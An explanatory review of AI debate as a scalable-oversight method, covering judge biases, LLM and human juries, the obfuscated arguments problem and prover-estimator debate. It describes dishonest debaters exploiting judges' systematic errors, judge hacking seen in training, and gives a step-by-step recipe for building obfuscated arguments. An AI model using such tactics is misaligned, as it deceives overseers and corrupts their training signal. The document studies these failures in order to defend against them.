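In other tests, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93.4% of the time when given the true belief and 8.1% of the time when given the false one. Its overall accuracy was 50.8%, about what guessing would produce. The truth advantage was 87 points with the true belief and −84 points with the false one. Before the debates, the judge's accuracy had been 91.4% and 13.1%, so the debates moved it slightly further towards what it already believed.

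GPT-5.2 behaved similarly, falling from 16.7% to 5.6% when it started with the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest correction, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but still chose the false claim in four out of five debates.

These figures probably exaggerate how hard it is to correct a false belief. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model might have followed the first instruction without "believing" anything. This problem affects the human results less, and in those, debate reportedly corrected far more people than it misled.

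They think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That fits the reading experiments, where judges began with no view about the hidden story, so the honest debater had no false belief to overcome. The upward trend that Khan and colleagues found therefore provides little evidence about premise 2.

### Persuasion without an opponent

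People in the consultancy condition of the 2026 experiment became more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found something similar when people tried to check an AI's answers themselves. They recruited 106 non-expert freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone saw a detailed answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 generated to help them test its claims.

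The research questions made no overall difference. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, including when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants favoured evidence that agreed with the model because they knew it was usually right.

An earlier experiment of theirs included something closer to debate. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could chat with it answered 69% correctly, significantly fewer than the model alone (p = 0.003). A second group, who could also read an argument for each answer, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. At best, seeing both arguments kept people from lowering the model's accuracy.

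Recchia and colleagues also re-examined *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people did best when they exchanged no messages with the chatbot, and each additional message was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. One explanation is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy raises accuracy as long as the chatbot is mostly right, but it gives people no way to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

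None of these results directly tests debate, where an opponent can point out what the judge misses and both sides may be able to exploit the judge's weaknesses equally well. Khan and colleagues found that optimizing consultants lowered accuracy, whereas accuracy was higher with more persuasive debaters, so results with one speaker can be a poor guide to results with two. The single-speaker results do show that a judge's own checking may not make up for a missing opponent.

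### How a debater could use a judge's blind spots

The theory of debate explains more precisely why systematic errors are dangerous. In its mathematical versions, a debate stands in for a computation too large to carry out in full. Some steps of this computation depend on a person's answer to a question, typically one too simple to break down further. Asking more questions can average out random errors in these answers, but not systematic ones. When the errors are systematic, the computation has to reach its conclusion through different questions that people answer correctly.

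*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers what designers could assume about these errors. One possible assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, though designers don't know which ones. But that fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might correctly answer 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters decide which questions reach the judge, and they may learn to ask strange ones, nearly all from the 1% that people get wrong.

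Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. The post proposes a new rule that also lets Bob replace the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of questions with any answers he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions. A claim with several independent lines of evidence might survive this, while a claim that rests on one delicate judgment probably would not. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when an argument this robust exists.

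To stop Bob from exceeding his quota, the designers would keep a frozen copy of him from early in the debate. The copy decides which questions Bob may tamper with, and the designers test it on a random sample of questions to check that it allows tampering on a small enough fraction. UK AISI acknowledges that the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, and that it is unclear what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power.

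A reader pointed out that the rule could make some true claims impossible to defend, such as a claim about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers about programs, so Bob could overwrite every one of them. The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One suggestion was to put more effort into some questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and compare the results. Another was to raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little, though the person who suggested this admitted that it "isn't amazing".

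*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that they call for urgent work on solutions. Kenton and colleagues saw judge hacking in training, which makes this concern more concrete.

Systematic errors in human judgment can cause problems even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that do safety research without trying to sabotage it. The paper argues that the results will probably contain errors that nobody notices, because much of this research has no clear standard of success and human judgment of it is systematically flawed.

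The usual advice is to learn more about where people make mistakes. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in supervising AI and argue that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to the human side of supervision.

### Juries

Another response is to use several judges. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether pooling their verdicts, giving confident judges more weight, or letting judges talk to each other before deciding would produce a better training signal.

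Voting works well against random errors. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But if a shared bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore suggest that juries should be diverse. A trick that works on one judge should then fail on the others, provided they have different blind spots.

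The 2026 experiment tested several kinds of jury. For the human votes, the researchers grouped verdicts they had already collected. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any human condition (p = 0.028 for both increases). When two to four people discussed a debate for up to ten minutes, their individual accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before to 62.2% after. Discussion between one person and two language models didn't significantly improve the person's accuracy either.

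Juries of language models did worse. The first juries consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies were given a true general belief in their instructions, and the others were given a false one. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges were no better than three. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), largely because juries that began with a correct majority often ended up with the wrong answer.

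When the copies discussed the debate without having to agree, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority. But correct and incorrect minorities did not give in equally often. The table shows how often a minority judge changed its answer, in panels of identical models and in panels drawn from five different models:

| Panel | Correct minority judge gave in | Incorrect minority judge gave in |
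|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the identical panels, judges who were wrong kept their position more often than judges who were right. The researchers say this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that the false instructions may have influenced the models more strongly than the true ones. The judges had no reward for winning the discussion, so the result is at most indirect evidence about debaters.

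Mixed panels reversed the pattern, although the difference between mixed and identical panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion also raised the accuracy of seven mixed judges from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). This is the best evidence so far that diversity helps model juries, but the mixed judges differed in both demographic persona and underlying model, so either could be responsible. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, the combination their other results support.

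Juries can also combine numerical scores instead of votes. *RoPoLL* shows that a single faulty judge can distort a simple average without limit, and proposes a more robust average that works even when up to half of the judges are adversarial. This would protect a jury from a few bad judges, but not from a mistake that most of the judges share.

A debater trained against a jury would have reason to look for such shared mistakes. The debaters in the 2026 experiment argued for claims the researchers had chosen in advance, so the results show how juries do on average, not how they would do against the most misleading claim available. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposes the stricter standard of judging a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. By that standard, a jury that rejects nine false answers to a question still fails if the tenth persuades it more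 than the truth does.

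## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Even a judge with no biases depends on the debaters to show what is wrong with a false argument. In debates between people at OpenAI, the honest debater sometimes knew that the opponent's argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters understood physics better than the judges did. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

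The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show what the toy springs do, but none of the debaters could easily explain the behavior. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could see only in quotations. They settled on physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar to the judge.

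The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and wanted participants to feel that lying put a debater at a fundamental disadvantage. Ordinary free-text debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on each and could question the debaters. So the team gave up on statistical comparisons and instead repeatedly ran debates, looked for tactics that let the dishonest debater win, and changed the rules to block them.

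### Tactics that new rules could block

The team believed that changes to the rules could deal with several of these tactics:

- **Evasion.** A dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. Under the new rules, debaters stated separate claims and objections, and each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim.
- **Misleading implication.** A debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.
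- **Ambiguity.** A debater could use a vague phrase and decide later what it meant. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions an earlier copy of the debater.

One of the iceberg debates shows why ambiguity needed a special remedy. A debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water in the tub spills over. "The iceberg" could mean either the ice alone, which does displace more water than before, or the ice and the trapped air together, whose total displacement doesn't change. The debater could choose the first meaning if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, and the second if the opponent denied that the water would spill over.

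In cross-examination, the opponent asks a copy of the debater, saved just after it wrote the ambiguous phrase, what the phrase means. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If several copies give the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever part that answer makes false. If their answers differ, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. This would be easy with AI models. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters had to backtrack and replay the debate when an answer surprised the opponent. The team also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

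The rules also had to determine which claim to debate next. Barnes explained the solution in a 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next claim. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is recovers more than it gave up when it reaches the flaw. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to reach. The rule therefore depends on the honest debater knowing which claims lead to the flaw.

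### A flaw that Barnes could not find

In one debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

Arguing the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. The principle seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should squirt farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

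Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on a judge preferring the argument about perpetual motion for its simplicity. That would require the judge to weigh two large arguments against each other, and the purpose of narrowing the debate was to leave the judge with one small claim.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, concluded that a dishonest debater can often create such a situation deliberately. They called the result the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false, and three further conditions hold:

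1. A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so long that looking through it in any simple way is unlikely to turn up one of those steps.
3. Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

A judge could reject arguments like this if honest arguments never looked the same, but some do:

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks like it |
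|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | False, and both debaters know it | True, and both debaters know it |
| Effect of a few false steps | They make the argument invalid | They would make the argument invalid |
| Length | Too long to find a false step by random search | Too long to find a false step by random search |
| What the opponent says | There is an error somewhere, but I can't say where | There is an error somewhere, but I can't say where |
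| A step picked at random | Almost always correct | Always correct |

The judge can tell the two arguments apart if the honest debater can convince the judge that the opponent would have found any real error in the honest argument. Sometimes the honest debater can't do this because the opponent would have missed such an error. At other times the honest debater is rightly confident that the opponent would have found it, but that confidence rests only on long experience with similar problems, which the judge can't check.

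Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge can check 50 steps picked at random. The judge finds the false one 50 times in 10,000, or 0.5% of the time. The chance improves quickly as the number of false steps increases:

| False steps among 10,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

If both debaters present arguments of this length and the dishonest one's contains a single false step, the judge finds no flaw in 99.5% of debates. If the judge guesses in those debates, the honest debater wins 50.25% of all debates and the dishonest one wins 49.75%, so the truth advantage is half a percentage point.

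The judge could follow a fixed rule instead of guessing. Accepting every argument that the opponent fails to refute would let nearly all obfuscated arguments through. Rejecting every long argument that might hide an error would stop them, but it would also prevent the honest debater from establishing any true conclusion that needs a long argument.

Checking all 10,000 steps would solve the problem, but Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who could check them all would not need an elaborate debate. Both debaters could instead write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

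### How to build one

A debater doesn't need to know where the error is to build an obfuscated argument, or even whether its answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano give roughly this recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help you support your answer.
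4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
6. Defend those claims in the same way, and keep going.

If the answer is wrong, then either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer. The honest debater can't tell which, because the subclaim was about as likely to be true as false. Attacking the wrong part means disputing something true, while letting a false subclaim pass gives the opponent a false assumption to build on.

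Each repetition adds places where the error could be without adding more errors. Cross-examination doesn't help much, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either. It can state every claim precisely and answer every question consistently without revealing the error.

Suppose F is a false claim and A is a statement that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A then F", which together imply F. In formal logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false.

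To defend "A", the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement, B. It asserts "if B then A", and also that "if B then A" implies A. It uses a statement C in the same way to defend "if A then F". There are now four assertions, and again exactly one is false:

| What is actually the case | The only false assertion |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B then A |
| A is false, B is false | "If B then A" implies A |
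| A is true, C is true | If C then "if A then F" |
| A is true, C is false | "If C then 'if A then F'" implies "if A then F" |

If all three statements are independent coin flips, each of the four assertions has a 25% chance of being the false one. A third round gives eight assertions, and fourteen rounds give 16,384, only one of which is false. An honest debater who guesses at every fork reaches the false assertion in one of every 16,384 debates on average.

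The same difficulty can make the method fail in the prime-counting example, where Alice splits her total in two and Bob says which half is wrong. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but must estimate over longer ones. Both happen to know the true total for one long range, and Alice claims slightly more. She estimates each half and raises both estimates equally until they add up to her claimed total. Bob knows the total is too high, but his estimates are too rough for him to identify which half contains the excess.

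Suppose there are about a million short ranges and Alice's counts are wrong in eight of them. Bob has to guess in each of the twenty rounds of splitting, so he reaches one of the eight only about once in 131,000 debates. In the rest, he ends at a range Alice counted correctly, and the judge sees her proved right.

### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.

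The debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater reports that such a test says it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about numbers with factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also gives an argument in two steps:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
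2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that one of these steps is false, because the test shows that factors exist. But a debater who could always say which step was false could also find the factors. It could repeatedly split the range containing a factor, and about a thousand correct answers would lead it to a prime factor. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the two steps in the test's proof is false without saying which.

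The example has a small flaw, because the honest debater would always know which step to attack. One of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it, so step 2 must be false if X is below the square root, and step 1 must be false if X is above it. Making both steps about only the smaller prime restores the difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it contains none, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that there isn't one. A developer could also ban arguments that depend on a task known to be this hard. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments where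 the judge has no such clue, and they note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Arguments about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

To get more realistic cases, Barnes and Christiano built arguments for wrong answers to their physics questions and laid them out as trees. One tree defends the answer "It speeds up". That answer rests on two questions, and answering yes to both should imply that it is correct. Further questions support each of those answers, and so on. The argument fails if any answer in the tree is clearly worse than the honest alternative or doesn't follow from the answers beneath it.

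Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw other than checking every entry. At the early forks, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. In the ball-on-a-string problem, the honest debater spread its doubt evenly over every part of the argument. A reader remarked that its probabilities looked just like those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

The honest arguments were unwieldy too. One had about 30 entries when less than half of it was written out. Another had more than 20, with only one branch followed to the end. In the first, the debaters' widest disagreement about the probability of any claim at the end of a branch was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. Small doubts like these can still undermine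 a whole argument. If 30 independent claims are each 96% likely to be true, there is only a 29% chance that all of them are.

An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. An honest argument can differ too, if the debater reached its answer by intuition and then had to build a longer argument for the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an obfuscated argument "a bit fishy", because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is in that position most of the time.

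A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply described this as the obvious next step. But the honest debater may have no better reason for calling the argument obfuscated than having solved many problems and found that the opponent's approach tends to get messy.

### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

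The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the one false step in an argument of any length. A later proof that cross-examination extends the result to NEXP relies on the same assumption. NEXP is believed to be larger than PSPACE, and its problems may need exponentially long arguments.

Nobody expected real debaters to have such power. The hope was that an AI might think efficiently about a problem that would take people an enormous number of steps, then spell out only the disputed parts for the judge. Barnes and Christiano came to consider this "overly optimistic". They argue that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

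MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, gives Arthur one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it with a fast computation that may use random choices. If the claim is true, some proof must convince him with high probability, and if it is false, he must reject every proof with high probability. MA is much like NP, the class of problems whose solutions a judge can check, except that the check may use randomness.

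In MA, Arthur reads a single proof and nobody replies, so extra rounds of debate no longer extend what the judge can settle. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out complete arguments in language the judge understands and quote from each other's. The reply was that this was close to how debate might run in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write out. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, as long as they were small compared with the computation used to train the model.

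That excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Their concepts, like an AI's, may come from experience rather than a chain of steps. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent challenge either half, but neither debater would remember how well the rule had done on which examples.

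*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) formalizes this failure by describing an AI that can solve a problem in a few steps, each of which would take a person many steps to justify. To save work, one debater writes out only the short version, the other picks a step to dispute, and they expand only that step. But some steps may be questions that neither debater can answer. The first debater can then answer all of them and get exactly one wrong, and the second has to expand every step to find the error, so the method no longer saves work.

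The post also gives a version of the factoring example that works without changes. The dishonest debater divides the whole range of possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false.

### Where the problem arises and where it doesn't

Random checking is enough if an argument is short, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are false. For example, if a claim rests on hundreds of independent observations, only widespread error could overturn it, and 50 checks would probably reveal that. In other cases, the honest debater needs another way to find the flaw.

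In the QuALITY experiments, a debater can read the entire story and look for the passage that contradicts its opponent. In a debate about whether a program is correct, an input on which it fails would prove that it isn't, but that input could be hard to find if the program fails on only one in a billion.

Greater skill may help if it gives the honest debater better concepts for locating the flaw. But it might not help, because both debaters are copies of the same model, so the dishonest one improves too. It can replace any subclaim that has become easy to judge with one that neither debater can judge better than chance. The factoring example shows that even very capable debaters cannot find some flaws unless they can solve problems that seem intractable.

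How often this happens outside cryptography is an open question. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the possible error over many steps, and suspected that this is often hard to do. If people could recognize when it is easy, they could distrust long arguments only in those cases. The reply was that milder cases are common. For example, a debater asked to find the best of something can give its best answer so far while knowing that more work might find a better one. Giving the opponent more computing power may be enough to expose a poor answer in such cases, although factoring would require an enormous amount.

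### Whether it has happened in practice

The evidence from the physics debates is limited. Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and concluded that people could get good at it with practice. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically". Shah (2021) summarized the work in his newsletter issue *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* and was unsure whether to expect the problem in practice.

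Published debates between language models seem to include no clear case yet of a false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. To establish one, experimenters would have to show that both debaters privately believed the conclusion was false and that neither could identify the false step when asked. Debate experiments usually record only the verdict and which answer was correct.

Most known failures have other explanations, such as a judge who ignored a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out, or an honest debater who missed evidence in the story. The closest case is in the study by Jiang and colleagues, where the honest debater may sometimes have been defending a guess. But a debater that guessed its answer can't reliably tell that its opponent is wrong, so such debates don't meet the definition.

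These experiments were also unlikely to produce an obfuscated argument. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues imposed word limits that left no room for an argument with thousands of steps. Most of the debates were also in free text, where Barnes and Christiano found it less obvious how much obfuscation helped. A dishonest debater could already win there by being vague, changing the subject or deliberately misreading its opponent.

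## Debate protocols designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false but can't say where the error is. Since 2023, theorists have proposed rules that would let the honest debater win anyway. Like cryptographers, they state what each party can compute and then prove who wins. They model human judgment as a source that the debaters and the judge can consult one question at a time, and study how many questions a debate needs.

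### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the first debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan is to collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and analyze the rest. Spotting a clear flaw takes human judgment, so supervising the work directly would mean asking a person about every study. The debate has three steps instead:

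1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. Where the plan calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Alice can't hide an error here, because Bob can check every step she writes. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the human judge. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, so a person could give feedback on a whole legal contract after reading a few sentences.

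People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a further version has Alice predict the probability of each answer. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge asks the question repeatedly and compares the results with Alice's prediction. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote the main theorem for this version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs.

These guarantees apply only if Alice can write out the whole argument. An AI may solve a problem with shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of training data, and an argument in steps that people can check might be as long as the data. Under a standard assumption about computation, the version people can check is at most polynomially longer than the AI's own, but that can still be far too long. If the length is squared, for example, a million steps become a trillion.

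### Expanding only the disputed step

Recursive debate tries to avoid a full explanation by expanding only the step that the opposing debater disputes. Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. A full explanation would take a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000, which are her original 1,000 and the 1,000 that explain the step her opponent, Bob, disputes.

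In doubly-efficient debate, every step is simple enough for Bob to check. Here the steps are larger, and an obfuscated argument can eliminate the saving. Alice can claim to answer questions that neither debater can settle, and Bob may have to expand all 1,000 steps to find the one she got wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose this kind of bluff. He makes up a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks the copy which ranges contain a factor. If the copy says that none do, as Alice did, Bob can prove it wrong.

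This works only if Bob can create solved problems that look just like the real one, and for some problems, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one. A reader asked why the copy wouldn't just answer "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody knew how to show that the two problems were similar enough for that answer to count against Alice, but a different protocol with better properties was coming soon.

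### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The new protocol was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the error. He says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to identify an estimate that is wrong. Leaving aside some details of the scoring, the debate runs as follows:

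1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability for her answer, and the higher it is, the larger Alice's opening reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks her claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These estimates imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
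5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes.
6. When a claim is simple enough for a person to judge, the person's answer replaces Bob's new estimate.

For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% probability, but his estimates for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she gains 0.3 times the stake for that round, and Bob loses the same amount.

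In the argument about RSA-2048, Alice claims that the number has no prime factors, though both debaters know from a fast test that it does. For simplicity, we look only at the smaller of its two prime factors. Alice divides the range where this factor could be into ten parts and claims that none of them contains it. As far as either debater knows, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten parts.

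In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to pick the part that contains the factor, and he is wrong nine times out of ten. In prover-estimator debate, he gives Alice's overall claim a probability of 0%, so she gets no opening reward. He then gives each subclaim, "this part contains no factor", a probability of 90%, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. These estimates also imply 0% for the overall claim, which matches his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing when the two are compared. If Bob had treated the subclaims as independent, they would have implied 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and Alice could have gained from the inconsistency.

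Alice then picks one of the ten parts. Suppose the judge can search it directly, and Alice says that Bob's 90% is too low:

| Where the factor is | Probability | Alice's gain, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| In another part | 90% | +0.1 |
| In the part she picked | 10% | −0.9 |

Alice's average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also zero if she says "too high". If the part is too large to search, she can divide it into ten again. Bob then gives each smaller part 99%, and her average gain is again zero. Alice can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

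### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result for an honest Alice and another for a dishonest one. The first result is that if Alice knows the correct answers to the question and all the subclaims, and her argument is stable in a sense defined below, her average reward has a guaranteed minimum no matter how powerful Bob is.

If Alice sometimes lies, some Bob can limit her average reward to roughly the minimum an honest Alice would earn, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 60% of the time would get about 60% of that minimum, so she does best by always answering correctly. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable.

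The second result requires Bob to have "comparable" computing power, but the amount he needs can still be very large. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have, so training would have to find him some other way.

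Bob must also have access to the same knowledge and rules of thumb as Alice. One reader asked what stops Alice from hiding a flaw that she can see but Bob can't. The reply was that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger.

### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't cause a large error about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if having every subclaim's probability within ε of the truth guarantees that the conclusion's probability is within ρ × ε of the truth. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. This is the corrected definition from the July 2026 version of the paper. An earlier preprint used a different one, which led to an error in its main theorem.

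Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and Alice argues that most did. The majority would disappear only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. Bob would therefore have to lower his estimates for the favourable studies by 25 percentage points to make the conclusion look certainly false. A 25-point error changes the conclusion by 100 points, so ρ is 4.

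A proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable, with ρ = 100. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His estimate for each step is then off by only one percentage point, but together his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

The scoring rules show why this matters. Suppose the rules allow for a ρ of 4 and there is only one round of subclaims before the judge steps in. If Bob is honest, a truthful Alice gets 1/4² = 0.0625. The table shows what she gets if Bob insists that her true conclusion is false and keeps his estimates consistent with that:

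| Alice's true argument | Bob's error per subclaim | Alice's reward if Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies agree | 25 points | 0.25 |
| A proof with 100 necessary steps | 1 point | 0.01 |

In the debate about the drug, Bob loses four times as much by lying as by being honest. In the debate about the proof, he avoids most of his loss by lying, and Alice gets almost nothing for a sound argument. The developer could set the rules for a ρ of 100, but the guaranteed reward would then be only 1/100² = 0.0001, and noticing it would take many more debates.

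Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. For mathematics, where long chains of exact steps are normal, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate only for less exact claims.

### Objections to prover-estimator debate

One reader admired the technical work but thought it should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The reader thought the hard part was still accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and did not think the protocol solved the examples in Barnes and Christiano's original account.

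The factoring example supports the objection. The honest debater's case rests on a proof that the primality test is reliable, and a proof is unstable when every step is necessary. Prover-estimator debate stops Alice from benefiting from the false argument about factors, but it may also fail to reward the true argument about the test. The reader hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters' concepts let them quickly tell whether a step is correct, even if the full argument is long and unstable.

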